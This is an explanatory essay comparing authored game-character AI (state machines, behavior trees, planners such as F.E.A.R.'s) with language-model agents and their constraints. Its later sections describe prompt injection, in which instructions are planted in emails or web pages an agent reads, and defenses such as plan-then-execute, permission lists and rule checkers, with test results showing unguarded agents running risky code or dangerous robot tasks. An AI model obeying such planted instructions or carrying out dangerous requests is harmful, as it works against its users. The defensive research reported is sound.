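# Authored behavior in game AI and whether its lesson holds for autonomous AI agents

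## How game characters and AI agents choose what to do

Game AI is the software that controls non-player characters (NPCs), the video game characters that no person is playing, such as guards, soldiers, townspeople and monsters. Commercial studios have mostly given these characters authored behavior, which means that a person has written down the character's options, its priorities or the order of its actions. A program can instead learn behavior from data or find it by open-ended search. Studios like authored behavior largely because a designer can keep adjusting it until it suits the scene.

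An autonomous AI agent is a newer kind of program built around a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The model chooses its own next steps and carries them out with software tools such as a web search or a file editor. These agents now fix bugs in code, operate websites and handle customer requests.

Whether the studios' preference applies to building agents depends a good deal on how game characters and agents choose what to do. Both repeat a small computation that picks the next action based on the current situation. Designs differ in how much of that computation someone wrote in advance.

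### Finite-state machines

The finite-state machine is the simplest common design. It consists of named states, events, and written rules that specify which events move the character from one state to another. The character is always in exactly one state.

Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *Beyond Compartmentalized Actions*, explains the idea with the example of answering a telephone. In the first state, the phone sits on the table. When it rings, the character picks it up and says hello. If the caller wants the person who answered, the character moves to a conversation state; if the caller wants the character's sister, the character calls out her name. When the conversation ends, or the sister says she is coming, the character puts the phone back on the table. These rules are easy to write, but each situation he then adds requires revising rules that already worked. With call waiting, the character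 has to return to the first conversation after the second one ends, instead of putting the phone back on the table. In a burning building, the character has to beg any caller for help.

In a machine with n states, each state can have a transition to any of the other n − 1, so there are n(n − 1) possible transitions. Ten states allow 90, fifty allow 2,450 and a hundred allow 9,900. This growth is quadratic, so doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the number of possible transitions. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022), a review of the field, gives the figure as N², which also counts transitions from a state to itself. Kevin Dill (2013), in *What is Game AI?*, an introduction for game programmers, writes that transitions grow "exponentially". Taken literally, that is wrong, because a number that doubled with each added state would pass a quadrillion at fifty. Dill may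 have been thinking of designs that need a separate state for every combination of yes-or-no facts (on the phone, drinking, building on fire). The number of states then grows exponentially with the number of facts, and ten facts make 1,024 states.

Even quadratic growth is a problem. No sensible game uses all 2,450 possible transitions between fifty states, but a programmer who adds a fifty-first state has 100 new ones to consider, fifty leading in and fifty leading out. The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) describes this as the design's maintenance problem, because adding or removing a state can mean re-evaluating many transitions.

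*Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) describes how the problem arose during work on *No One Lives Forever 2*, a 2002 shooter. Each of a character's goals had its own state machine. Late in development, the team decided that characters should turn on the lights when they entered a dark room, so the programmers had to work out where the new behavior fit in every goal's state machine.

### Behavior trees and utility systems

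Game programmers developed the behavior tree in response to such problems, and Hill and Horswill, in *Unifying Behavior Trees and Logic Programming*, describe it as more common in games today than the state machine. A behavior tree is a hierarchy in which the behaviors at the bottom carry out actions, such as throwing a grenade or getting into a vehicle, and the parents above them only pick which child runs. Each state in a state machine contains the rules for leaving it, so every state depends on others. A behavior tree puts the rules for switching behaviors in the parent, so a programmer can write a child without knowing what its siblings are.

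According to *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI* (Isla, 2005), the core tree in *Halo 2*, a shooter by the studio Bungie, held about 50 behaviors. Parents could pick among their children in several ways (in sequence, at random, never the same one twice), but by far the most common was a prioritized list. The program goes down the list from the top, runs a yes-or-no test on each entry, and starts the first one that passes. It repeats this on every tick, at least 30 times a second, and if a higher entry starts to pass, it interrupts whatever is running below it.

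One such list has three entries:

1. player_in_vehicle_impulse
2. fight_behavior
3. enter_vehicle_behavior

The first entry is what Bungie called an impulse. It has its own test, but instead of its own action it has a pointer to a behavior that exists elsewhere, in this case enter_vehicle_behavior.

Suppose a friendly soldier is standing next to an empty vehicle, an enemy is in view, and the player is on foot. The first test fails because the player is not in a vehicle. The second passes because there is an enemy to fight, so the soldier fights and the program never reaches the third entry.

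Now the player drives up in a vehicle while the enemy is still there. On the next tick the first test passes, so the program follows the pointer and the soldier stops fighting and climbs in. Nobody had to write a transition from fighting to boarding. The third entry is still useful because, when there is no enemy and the player is on foot, the first two tests fail and the soldier can take the empty vehicle.

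Isla points out that an entry's position in the tree matters as much as its test. When a squad leader dies, the game inserts a "flee" impulse at a fixed place in each follower's tree for a second or two. A soldier who is fighting may run, but one already climbing into the player's vehicle will not, because boarding is higher in the list. The ordering produces this behavior, so the designer didn't need to write a rule about leaders and vehicles.

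Bungie could have given each behavior a score and run the one with the highest. Isla rejected this for the large lists because, he argued, adjusting numbers to get a particular set of priorities works with two or three options but becomes almost impossible with twenty. Other studios do use scores, in designs called utility systems, which are common in strategy games and in simulations like *The Sims*. Dill, in *Dual-Utility Reasoning*, argues that these systems respond to subtle differences in a situation that yes-or-no tests miss. The textbook chapter *Utility systems* gives the example of a hungry character choosing between avocado toast and canteen slop. Each consideration becomes a number between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies them. Closeness is 1 divided by the distance in paces, and palatability is 1 for toast and 0.1 for slop. Toast 50 paces away scores 0.02 and slop 10 paces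 away scores 0.01, so the character walks to the toast. If the slop were 4 paces away, it would score 0.025 and the character would choose it instead. Designers rarely have a principled way to set such numbers, so they tune them until the choices look right. They also add a small bonus to whatever the character is already doing, which keeps it from switching back and forth between two nearly equal options.

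### Planners

In both state machines and behavior trees, a person writes the rules for which behaviors give way to which others. Monolith Productions avoided writing most of those rules for *F.E.A.R.*, a 2005 shooter, by building a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The developers wrote the goals, each describing how the world should be, and a set of actions. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the character can do it, and effects, which hold afterwards. This design comes from STRIPS, a planner that the Stanford Research Institute developed around 1970 and used to guide a wheeled robot.

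Orkin explains planning with a hungry character called Alma, whose goal is to stop being hungry. Two actions would achieve this. Ordering a pizza has a cost of 2.0 and the precondition that she knows the phone number. Baking a pie has a cost of 8.0 and the precondition that she has a recipe. The developer assigns the costs to express a preference. If Alma has both the phone number and the recipe, the planner chooses the pizza because it has the lower cost. If she has only the recipe, she bakes the pie. If she has neither, no plan exists and she stays hungry.

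Planning is hardly better than a priority list when each plan is a single action, but the difference shows once actions chain. Orkin supposes that ordering pizza also requires money, and that Alma has none in the house. The planner then looks for an action that would give her money, finds a trip to the bank, and puts it first. If the drive has an action cost of 7.0 (a number not from Orkin), the pizza plan totals 9.0 while the pie plan stays at 8.0. Alma therefore bakes, even though no one wrote a rule that people without cash should bake.

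*F.E.A.R.* finds the chain of actions with the lowest total cost using A*, a search algorithm better known for finding routes across a map. In planning, places on the map correspond to states of the world, roads to actions, and the length of each road to the action's cost.

Three kinds of character given the same two goals, patrol and kill the enemy, behaved differently. The soldier patrolled and then fired his weapon. The assassin moved about cloaked, stuck to a wall, and dropped down to attack with his fists. The rat had no attacking action, so the planner found no way to satisfy the second goal and the rat kept patrolling. When a player held a door shut with his body, a soldier tried the door, then kicked it, then dived through a window, searching for a new plan after each failure. Handling the lights that caused so much trouble in the earlier game would have required one new action and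 one new precondition on movement. Orkin writes that older techniques could have produced any single behavior in *F.E.A.R.*, but that the combination of all of them had become unmanageable.

### Language-model agents and workflows

*DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on using agents in engineering, adopts a definition that fits in a line: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". (LLM stands for large language model.) A tool is a function that the model can ask for. It has a name, a description in ordinary language and a fixed format for its inputs. The code, prompts and tools around the model make up the scaffold, and the scaffold does the actual running. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) has an example in which a user wants the passport of an employee named Alice. In outline the loop goes like this:

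1. The scaffold sends the model the user's request and the list of tools.
2. The model produces a piece of structured text that names the tool SEARCH_EMPLOYEE and gives "Alice" as the input.
3. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result, Alice's employee number, to the text that the model receives next.
4. The model names GET_DOCUMENT, with that number as input, and the scaffold fetches the passport.
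5. The model produces an ordinary answer with no tool request in it, and the loop ends.

Real systems add parts to this loop. In the version Xu (2026) describes in *AI Agent Systems*, the scaffold also retrieves stored memory before each step and checks the proposed action before running it. At step t, the model draws an action from a probability distribution π(a | oₜ, mₜ), where oₜ is the latest observation and mₜ is the retrieved memory, so the same observation and memory can lead to different actions on different runs. Developers commonly cap the number of rounds because, as *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) warns, an agent whose loop has no effective limit can keep calling models and tools indefinitely.

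A workflow combines the same parts differently. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "workflow" for systems in which code fixes the path in advance, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. As a workflow, the passport request would take two lines of code, one to search for the name and one to fetch the document for the number that comes back. The model might only extract the name from the user's sentence. If the company employs two people called Alice, the workflow does whatever its programmer planned for that case, and the programmer may not have planned for it. An agent can look at the two results and search again or ask the user which Alice she means, but it can also pick the wrong one. The guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for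 problems where the number of steps can't be predicted.

Many systems fall in between. In *GraphFlow* (2026), an agent can write or edit a diagram of a process and launch it, but the diagram then fixes the order of steps, and the software calls a model only at points marked in the diagram. The meta-tools in *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* fix less of the order. In the passport example, a single tool, GET_EMPLOYEE_AND_DOCUMENT, makes both calls, so the model has one fewer decision to make. The example is hypothetical, but the paper reports that such duplicated tool calls also occur in real workloads. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) leaves the model's inner loop alone and has a person define what starts the agent, what counts as done, how to verify the result and when to stop.

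### What a person writes in each design

"Authored" therefore means something different for each design.

| Design | What people write | What the running program settles |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state machine | Every state and every transition | Which written transition applies now |
| Behavior tree | The behaviors, their tests and their priority | Which entry passes first |
| Utility system | The actions and the scoring formulas | Which action scores high at this moment |
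| Planner | Goals, actions, preconditions, effects and costs | The order of the actions |
| Workflow | The order of the steps and the prompt for each | The content of each step |
| Language-model agent | The prompt, the tools and the stopping conditions | Which tool to use, with what input, in what order, and usually when the task is finished |

It is more useful to compare the systems in the table by which part a person wrote than to rank them from fully authored at the top to barely authored at the bottom. The ranking doesn't quite work because a workflow has a stricter order than a planner but much looser content, since a language model may write anything inside a step.

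In both the planner and the agent, people write the actions and leave the order open. In *F.E.A.R.*, the order follows from things that people wrote. A developer who wonders why Alma baked can add 7.0 and 2.0, compare the sum with 8.0, and change a cost. An agent's rule for turning a situation into a choice came out of training, and there is no list of costs to add up. People may also specify very little of what an agent can do. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes agents whose actions are snippets of program code, which the scaffold executes. Such an agent may have very few tools and still be able to do nearly anything a computer program can do, whereas Alma can only order a pizza or bake a pie.

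### Academic AI and game AI

These designs can serve different purposes. Dill, who worked on the strategy game *Kohan 2*, distinguishes academic AI from game AI by purpose. For academic AI, he borrows Wikipedia's definition of an intelligent agent as one that perceives its surroundings and "takes actions that maximize its chances of success". Game AI, in his account, exists to let developers create a particular experience for the player. He compares it to film animation. Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon coyote who never catches his bird, often does the opposite of what would maximize his chances, and audiences don't complain about the animation. Dill doesn't think "fun" is the right name for the goal, because some games are meant to create fear or suspense, or to tell a story.

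The distinction between academic AI and game AI is not strict. Dill himself grants that academic AI also includes attempts to model human thought, which have little to do with maximizing anything. The two fields also share techniques. STRIPS began as a way of working out plans for a robot, and *F.E.A.R.* uses a descendant of it to stage gunfights; Wardrip-Fruin calls such methods authoring tools when games use them. A single utility system design can serve both purposes. *Utility systems* advises always taking the highest-scoring action in something like a strategy game, where the character should make the best move. For other kinds of character, it describes choosing randomly among the high-scoring actions, because a character that always does the best thing starts to look like a robot.

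## The argument from game AI and the evidence behind it

Someone who thinks that builders of AI agents should follow the game studios could argue as follows:

1. After decades of practice, studios choose authored behavior over behavior that scores as high as possible on some objective.
2. They choose it because they can constrain, inspect and tune it. They can limit in advance what a character does, trace why it did something, and make a small edit that changes the behavior they meant to change and little else.
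3. Those properties matter at least as much for agents that act in the real world.
4. Agents can have them at a bearable cost.

If all four premises are true, people who build agents should specify more of an agent's behavior in advance instead of leaving it to the model.

No single author seems to have set out all four premises, so this version of the argument combines claims from several. Kelley (2024) comes closest in *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents*, arguing that builders of language-model agents should use what game developers and roboticists have learned about behavior trees. In Dendron, Kelley's software library, a programmer writes the tree, and some of its nodes use a language model. One kind of node gives the model a multiple-choice question, such as whether the user is trying to end the conversation. The model can then recognize "peace out!"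 as well as "goodbye", while the tree determines what happens next. Kelley favors this arrangement because language models fail in unexpected ways, and because behavior trees are easy to recombine and can guarantee some things about when the nodes that use the model run. These reasons bear on the two premises about agents. The first two premises present the studios' long preference for authored behavior as evidence, which Kelley doesn't do.

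An industry's choices are a good guide for others only if they share its reasons. If studios wrote their characters' behavior by hand just because game consoles were slow, builders of agents that run in data centers could learn little from that choice.

### What studios choose

Writers over two decades agree that most game characters are authored. Sweetser and Wiles (2005), in *Scripting Versus Emergence*, wrote that almost every commercial game used scripts or state machines for at least part of the game. Dill (2013) wrote that very few games had used machine learning for their core AI. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still count behavior trees among the most widely used techniques. They work at Electronic Arts (EA), which publishes the *EA SPORTS FC* football games and the *Battlefield* shooters.

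Some games are exceptions. Game Developer's *When artificial intelligence in video games becomes artificially intelligent* lists several games with more advanced AI, including *Black & White*, which used machine learning. *F.E.A.R.* is also on the list, but people wrote its characters' goals and actions, so their behavior was still authored even though it wasn't scripted.

The first premise also conflates whether a person writes the behavior or a program learns it with whether the character tries to win. Hand-written characters can try to win, as those with utility systems do in strategy games. A studio can also train a character to move like a human instead of training it to be unbeatable. Dan Kline, a former technical designer on *The Sims 4*, said in 2013 that "everybody hates to lose to Deep Blue", the chess computer. That is a reason to avoid opponents that are too strong, but not a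 reason to write their behavior by hand.

### The case for control

Dill considers how someone trained in academic AI might approach a game, by writing a formula for the experience they want players to have and then using machine learning to maximize it. But a game designer defines that experience, describes it in ordinary words, and may not program. Nobody knows how to write a formula for "excitement" or "cool attitude".

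He accepts formulas, since utility systems are made of them, as long as developers keep authorial control, meaning that they can keep adjusting a character until it produces the intended experience. Handing the character's behavior over to a learning algorithm makes that much harder.

Developers adjust characters repeatedly because no one gets them right the first time. They test a character, fix the worst problem and test again. The worst problems are what Dill calls artificial stupidity, such as walking into a wall or ignoring a player who is shooting. Any fix can cause a subtler problem elsewhere, and Dill argues that a simple algorithm helps because a programmer can keep more of it in mind and foresee the side effects. This cycle of testing and fixing is the clearest support for the second premise, because it explains why developers would want to trace a decision and make a small edit,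 which they do in every round.

But developers also want what Dill calls reactivity, which competes with control. A reactive character senses what is happening and picks an action that suits the situation. Developers can directly change what a scripted character does, but with a reactive character they have to change how it evaluates situations and think through the consequences.

A designer might want the hungry character, who chose toast 50 paces away over slop 10 paces away, to eat the slop in that scene. Raising the slop's palatability from 0.1 to 0.3 achieves this, because the slop then scores 0.03 and the toast 0.02. But the change also affects scenes the designer wasn't thinking about. Anywhere in the game, the character will now choose slop if the toast is more than 3⅓ times as far away, whereas before the toast had to be more than 10 times as far away.

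Dill doesn't think there is one right balance between scripting and reactivity. *World of Warcraft* has heavily scripted characters and gives players a predictable experience, whereas strategy games and *The Sims* need more reactivity. He says there are excellent games of both types. So his argument supports keeping the ability to tune a character, which is a weaker conclusion than that designers should write as much of its behavior as possible.

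Ben Sunshine-Hill, another game AI specialist, took a harder line against emergent behavior, which arises when simple rules interact in ways that nobody planned, in a short talk at the 2013 Game Developers Conference. According to Game Developer's *Why you shouldn't rely on emergent behavior in your game AI* (2015), he argued that developers should know exactly why their AI does what it does, and that players should find it believable and not surprising. The talk was part of a session of rants, so it is better evidence of what an experienced developer values than of how games built either way turn out. ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, gives the more practical reason that a developer will have a hard time persuading the quality assurance department, which has to test the behavior, to accept something very unpredictable.

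Some reasons for wanting control apply only to games. *Good AI is Predictable* (Steckly, 2016) argues that unpredictable enemies push players into cautious play, which most of them find boring, and that players feel clever when they trick predictable ones. It makes an exception for characters that stand in for a human opponent. An email agent should not be easy for strangers to trick, so to the extent that studios author characters for this reason, their choice is no guide to how agents should be built.

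### Scripted and emergent worlds

Sweetser and Wiles compare scripted and emergent design for whole game worlds, including their characters. In a scripted world, a gun can break a particular window only if someone has connected the two in the code. In an emergent world, developers give bullets and glass general properties and write a rule for what happens when they meet, so any gun can break any glass. Sweetser and Wiles compare the two approaches on five issues that come up in developers' writing and talks.

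| Issue for developers | Scripted world | Emergent world |
|---|---|---|
| Design, implementation and testing | People build and test each interaction by hand | More planning and tuning at the start, then people reuse types of object |
| Later changes | One change can mean revising everything it affects | Changing a type changes every object of that type |
| Creative control | Full | Harder to tell a particular story |
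| Uncertainty | No unplanned events, but inconsistencies require extensive testing | Testers may miss harmful surprises |
| Guiding the player | Easy, because developers know what the player will do | Harder, and players need more feedback |

Players of *Deus Ex*, for example, attached proximity mines to walls, climbed them like ladders and left the map. The developers hadn't foreseen it.

The comparison supports part of the second premise. Scripting gives designers more control over what happens but makes later changes harder. A designer can easily edit one scripted window, but making every window breakable requires finding them all. How easily authored behavior can be tuned therefore depends on the size of the system and the kind of edit. This is consistent with the trouble Monolith's programmers had when they added light switches to *No One Lives Forever 2*.

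Emergent worlds are also authored in a sense, because people write the rules about bullets and glass. Sweetser and Wiles recommend a compromise in which developers fix the boundaries, such as the story and the objectives, and let behavior emerge inside them. The corresponding lesson for agents would be that developers should set limits on what agents do and let them choose the steps.

### Interviews with people who build game characters

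In *"It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time"*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed 17 people who create characters and other game-playing programs. Seven worked at AAA (big-budget) studios, four at independent studios and six at research labs.

All three groups went through similar phases. They designed the character and specified its task, connected it to the game, chose an architecture, implemented it, evaluated it, debugged its behavior, and packaged it for release. They went back and forth between these phases and didn't always follow the same order, which matches Dill's account of testing and fixing in a loop. Problems arose in implementation, evaluation and debugging.

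Seven of the 17 interviewees stressed control over the character's behavior. This is better evidence for the second premise than an essay by a single developer, but it doesn't show how much control matters compared with other reasons. Interviewees who didn't stress control may still want it, and six of the 17 worked in labs, which don't face the same pressure to ship a game.

Six years later, Sestini and colleagues give a similar mixture of reasons. They list seven requirements for a learned character in a commercial game. Several are about control, requiring that designers can shape the behavior, find and fix bugs, and fit the learned part into a larger system. Others concern computing resources, including short training times and a network small enough to run on a player's machine. On evaluation, they write that learned characters often act as black boxes, so developers find them hard to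 trust. They also say they know of no tool that lets designers shape the qualitative behavior of a learned character in production.

### Learned characters in 2025 and 2026

Studios have begun to use machine learning to control parts of a character's behavior. Sestini and colleagues tested this in two of EA's games with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. In *EA SPORTS FC 25*, the goalkeeper's hand-written AI is a state machine whose positioning state is itself a state machine. Players could see the sudden switches between states, and the system had become hard to extend. The team replaced the positioning state with a trained network and kept the other states, such as saving.

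An earlier paper from the same group, *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025), describes a blind test of this goalkeeper. An experienced player played 400 short seven-a-side games, each with either the learned or the hand-written goalkeeper, chosen at random. The learned one saved more of the player's shots. The player also called its movement "much more realistic" and found it more enjoyable to play with or against. This is only one person's judgment, but it goes against the idea that authored behavior gives players a better experience. The hand-written goalkeeper had also become hard to maintain, which complicates the claim about tuning.

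In *Battlefield 6*, the researchers trained only the soldiers' movement. The learned movement became one leaf of a behavior tree, and aiming and shooting stayed hand-written. A soldier with learned movement won 11 of 20 duels against a fully hand-written one. Twenty duels are too few to show which fights better, but the researchers mainly wanted more natural movement. They conclude that studios should use learning to supplement hand-written systems instead of replacing them.

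Embark Studios drew the line in much the same place in *Arc Raiders*, a shooter with large walking robots as enemies. *Learning to Move* (Singh-Blom, 2026), a talk by the studio's machine learning research lead, describes how the studio used reinforcement learning to teach the robots to walk, run and stumble. In an interview with 80 Level, *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI*, Singh-Blom explained that learning handles only this movement. A behavior tree might direct a robot to go forward, for example, and if there is a box in front of it, the trained network determines whether it goes over or around the box. Flying drones don't use learning because ordinary control methods work for them.

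Virgil Watkins, the design director of *Arc Raiders*, credited the robots' clever behavior to the studio's designers and engineers: "That's just us in the way we author them". He was rejecting the belief of many players that the robots were learning their habits and hiding places (PC Gamer, *Congrats, you played yourself, Arc Raiders' machines aren't actually learning*).

Yet Embark wanted some behavior that nobody had planned. The team once found a robot inside a dome and never worked out how it had got there, and Singh-Blom describes such moments as fun. He says the studio almost cut the learned movement several times because the animation wasn't good enough, but kept it because the emergent play was so valuable. Keeping it for that reason goes against Sunshine-Hill's advice, although the developers still author the robots' decisions about where to go and what to do. When the developers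 see something they like in a player's video, they tune the movement by building training scenarios that encourage it.

Characters that run on language models are at an earlier stage. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury et al., 2026) reviews 42 papers on such characters and on similar agents in virtual worlds. In 15 of the papers, the model produced only dialogue and did not control movement or the state of the game. Designers steered the character with prompt templates in 38 of the 42, but only five papers offered an authoring tool, and 23 named the conflict between control and emergent behavior as an open problem. One system avoids the conflict by having the model write several versions of each line before release, and a simple algorithm then picks among the approved versions during play. Most of these systems are research prototypes, so they are evidence of how hard such characters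 are to control, not of what studios have chosen.

The EA and Embark examples narrow the first premise. Embark now accepts learned movement, and EA does so at least in experiments, but people still write most of the higher-level decisions.

### Processor budgets, slow training and habit

Studios might have ended up with authored characters even if they didn't care much about control, possibly because computing power was limited. A game has to draw the world, simulate its physics and run its characters many times a second, often on a cheap console. Sweetser and Wiles considered state machines ideal for game development partly because they need little computing power and testing time.

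The limits are still tight. EA's goalkeeper has 200 microseconds to read the state of the game, run its network and return an action. The team met that limit with a network of about 300,000 parameters, which took 170 microseconds on the slowest machine they tested. Mian and colleagues reviewed language-model characters and found reported response times of about 2.6 to 15 seconds for large models running in the cloud. Even 2.6 seconds is 13,000 times the goalkeeper's limit, though a delay matters less in a conversation than in a save. They also estimate that a game with a million daily players, each having 50 exchanges with characters, would make 50 million model calls a day.

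Agents rarely face limits like these. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug can wait several minutes and pay for the computing one task at a time. So when a studio chose authored behavior to save processor time, that choice is not evidence about agents. Much of the evidence from older games probably counts for less for this reason. The limits explain less about the goalkeeper, because its learned part runs within them and still sits inside a hand-written system.

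Slow training is another explanation. One engineer in Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann's interviews could collect only five samples a second from a game, where a sample is roughly one step of the character's experience. At that rate, a million samples take more than two days. The *FC 25* team ran five copies of the game at once and got about 120 samples a second, or a million in a little over two hours. That is still slower than research environments, which can produce thousands a second. Training the goalkeeper initially took two to four days, but the team cut this to about 12 hours so that a developer could start a run in the evening and have a new goalkeeper the next day.

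Development can also take a lot of labor. Singh-Blom says that the movement system in *Arc Raiders* took five to ten person-years. Probably Dance's blog post *Why Video Game AI does not Use Machine Learning* (2020) lists as its first reason that machine learning is hard and far from solved for playing games. On this account, most studios had no practical way to make a good learned character, so they never turned one down.

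This seriously weakens the inference from game AI to agents. Someone building an agent starts with a language model that another company has already trained and that can choose its own steps. Game studios mostly lacked that option, so their not using it is weak evidence about agents.

But slow training is also partly a problem of control. If players discover an easy way to score against the learned goalkeeper, EA's team needs two to four more hours of training to correct it, and repeated corrections make the network more likely to lose things it learned before. A developer who has to wait hours to see the effect of each change can't tune a character finely. Some of what looks like a rival explanation therefore supports the second premise. It supports the need for quick feedback and edits with limited side effects, which a builder of agents might get without writing the order of the steps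 by hand.

Habit is harder to measure. The *Game Developer* article that lists *Black & White* also argues that when a studio's production process and culture don't suit new AI techniques, it is hard to persuade the team to rework everything unless the benefits are clear. The existing characters may also be good enough. AI4Media's *Roadmap on AI Technologies & Applications* (2022), from a European research network, suggests that the industry may regard NPC AI as solved for gameplay purposes. If studios mostly keep what they have and copy each other, decades of games provide far fewer independent tests than the number of games implies.

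Embark had little established process to protect. Singh-Blom joined in early 2019, a couple of months after the studio started, and the team took its methods for moving the robots from robotics research. The team still used behavior trees and utility systems for the robots' decisions. This suggests that habit isn't the only reason studios author behavior, although a new studio can hire people with old habits. Singh-Blom expects to move more of the decisions into the learned part as the models improve, so the division between authored and learned behavior at Embark partly reflects what its models can do so far and may not last.

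## What it means to constrain an agent

According to the argument's second premise, studios prefer authored behavior partly because they can constrain it. A developer can limit a character or an agent in advance in three ways:

- by fixing the sequence of steps, as when a workflow always searches for an employee before it fetches a document
- by limiting the repertoire, which is the set of actions the character or agent may take
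- by limiting the surroundings, as when game designers mark the spots a soldier may fight from, or when an agent runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer

A developer can impose any one of these without the others. For example, the passport workflow fixes the order of the steps but not their content. In *F.E.A.R.*, each character has a fixed list of actions, which it can take in any order.

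### Fixing the sequence of steps

During the development of *F.E.A.R.* at Monolith, Orkin (2005) wrote in *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games* that designers sometimes wanted the same actions in the same order every time. For instance, a character should draw its weapon and then approach its target, but the planner could also produce a plan in which it approached first. The team could enforce an order only by adding preconditions, which made the actions harder to reuse. Orkin wanted a future version to have compound actions that the planner couldn't break up.

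In an agent workflow, a programmer fixes the order of steps. A model can also commit to its own order, which helps against prompt injection. In this attack, someone plants instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that resist such attacks. In one, plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, and the scaffold runs only those calls.

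Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. The model plans two calls in advance, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the address, though it can still change the text of the email. No person wrote this sequence, so an agent's steps can be constrained without being authored. The design suits tasks whose steps the model can foresee, and it works less well when the right call depends on the result of the previous one.

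### Limiting the repertoire in games

In *Halo 2*, a designer assigns a squad an order. Isla compares it to an order from a company commander, such as to hold a bunker until help arrives. The order determines where the soldiers may go and points to a style, a list of allowed and disallowed behaviors. A defensive style rules out charging and searching, and an aggressive one rules out self-preservation. A noncombatant style allows only idling and retreating.

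Styles work together with the prioritized lists in the behavior tree. Before an entry in such a list can run, it has to pass three checks:

1. Its tag has to fit the character's situation. Tags cover common conditions, such as whether the character is driving, riding as a passenger or on foot. Passengers, for example, can't flee or search.
2. The style has to allow the behavior.
3. The entry's own test has to pass.

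The soldier beside an empty vehicle in the earlier example fought because fighting came before entering a vehicle in his list. If a hypothetical style disallowed only fighting, the program would skip that entry and reach the next one, so the soldier would turn away from the enemy and climb into the vehicle. The style would guarantee that he doesn't fight, but what he does instead would depend on the rest of the list.

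*F.E.A.R.* limits the repertoire through what Orkin calls action sets. The soldier, the assassin and the rat shared their goals but not their sets. When an enemy appears, the planner works roughly like this:

1. It takes the more important goal, killing the enemy, and represents it as a world in which the fact "TargetIsDead" is true.
2. It looks for actions in the character's set that would make this fact true.
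3. The soldier has such actions. With the costs in Orkin's 2005 paper, attacking from where he stands costs 5, while going to cover and attacking from there costs 1 + 1 = 2, so he takes cover first.
4. The rat has none, so it goes back to patrolling.

The rat cannot attack because it has no action for attacking, so the developers never had to think of every way a rat might attack and ban each one. The whole game had only 36 actions, according to the same paper, so they could also read through everything any character was able to do. Late in development, the team made a new enemy, a flying drone, by combining the ghost's actions for moving through the air with the soldier's actions for shooting.

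### Permission lists and rules for agents

A tool permission list is an agent's counterpart to the action set. The scaffold refuses calls to any tool not on the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a strict version, the action-selector. In their example, a customer service chatbot can fetch a link to the customer's last order, or refer the customer to the settings page for passwords or the one for payment details. The model picks one of these actions and never sees the result, so text in the result can't influence it. They work through ten applications in this way, but they argue from the designs and don't measure how well any of them performs.

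A list of allowed tools either permits a tool or doesn't, which is too crude for many jobs. A bank's agent, for example, may need to send money to some people and not to others. Developers can handle this with rules that ordinary code checks before each action. *Halo 2*'s tags similarly make a behavior available only in certain situations.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules that constrain an agent. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The trigger is that the agent is about to make a transfer, the check is whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user first. If Bob is the user's son, the agent makes the transfer without asking. If he is a new colleague, the agent has to wait for approval. A rule can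 also stop the agent, run a prepared action instead, or have the model reconsider its choice.

### Tests of rule checking

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on three kinds of agent. They gave the first, which writes and runs code, 750 risky requests, 30 in each of 25 categories. By their counts, the agent went on to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper's headline figure is over 90%, which fits the counts if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. On review, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

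The second agent controlled a robot that handled household objects. Without rules, it carried out between 0% and 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of danger, and with rules it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. A single rule, which let the robot pour liquid only onto things listed as safe to get wet, such as houseplants, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. The third agent drove a car, and with the rules it obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. Checking a rule took a few milliseconds at most.

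The researchers wrote the code and robot rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks and took the driving rules from an earlier project. The results therefore show that rules can stop a danger someone has already described, but not that a developer would foresee every danger. Rules that a language model wrote did less well, catching 87.26% of the risky code and preventing law-breaking in five of the eight driving scenarios. One of these rules, meant to prevent unsafe pouring, banned all pouring.

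*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder comparison on 207 tasks with four language models. The tasks involved airline reservations, retail orders, and work with files and documents from the Toolathlon benchmark. The paper's own system, also called Soteria, has the model write a plan, uses a theorem prover to check the plan against formal rules, and then checks every tool call again before it runs. The table totals the rule violations for all four models.

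| Tasks | No guardrail | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 93 | 50 | 0 |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 71 | 52 | 0 |
| Toolathlon (43 tasks) | 141 | 110 | 0 |

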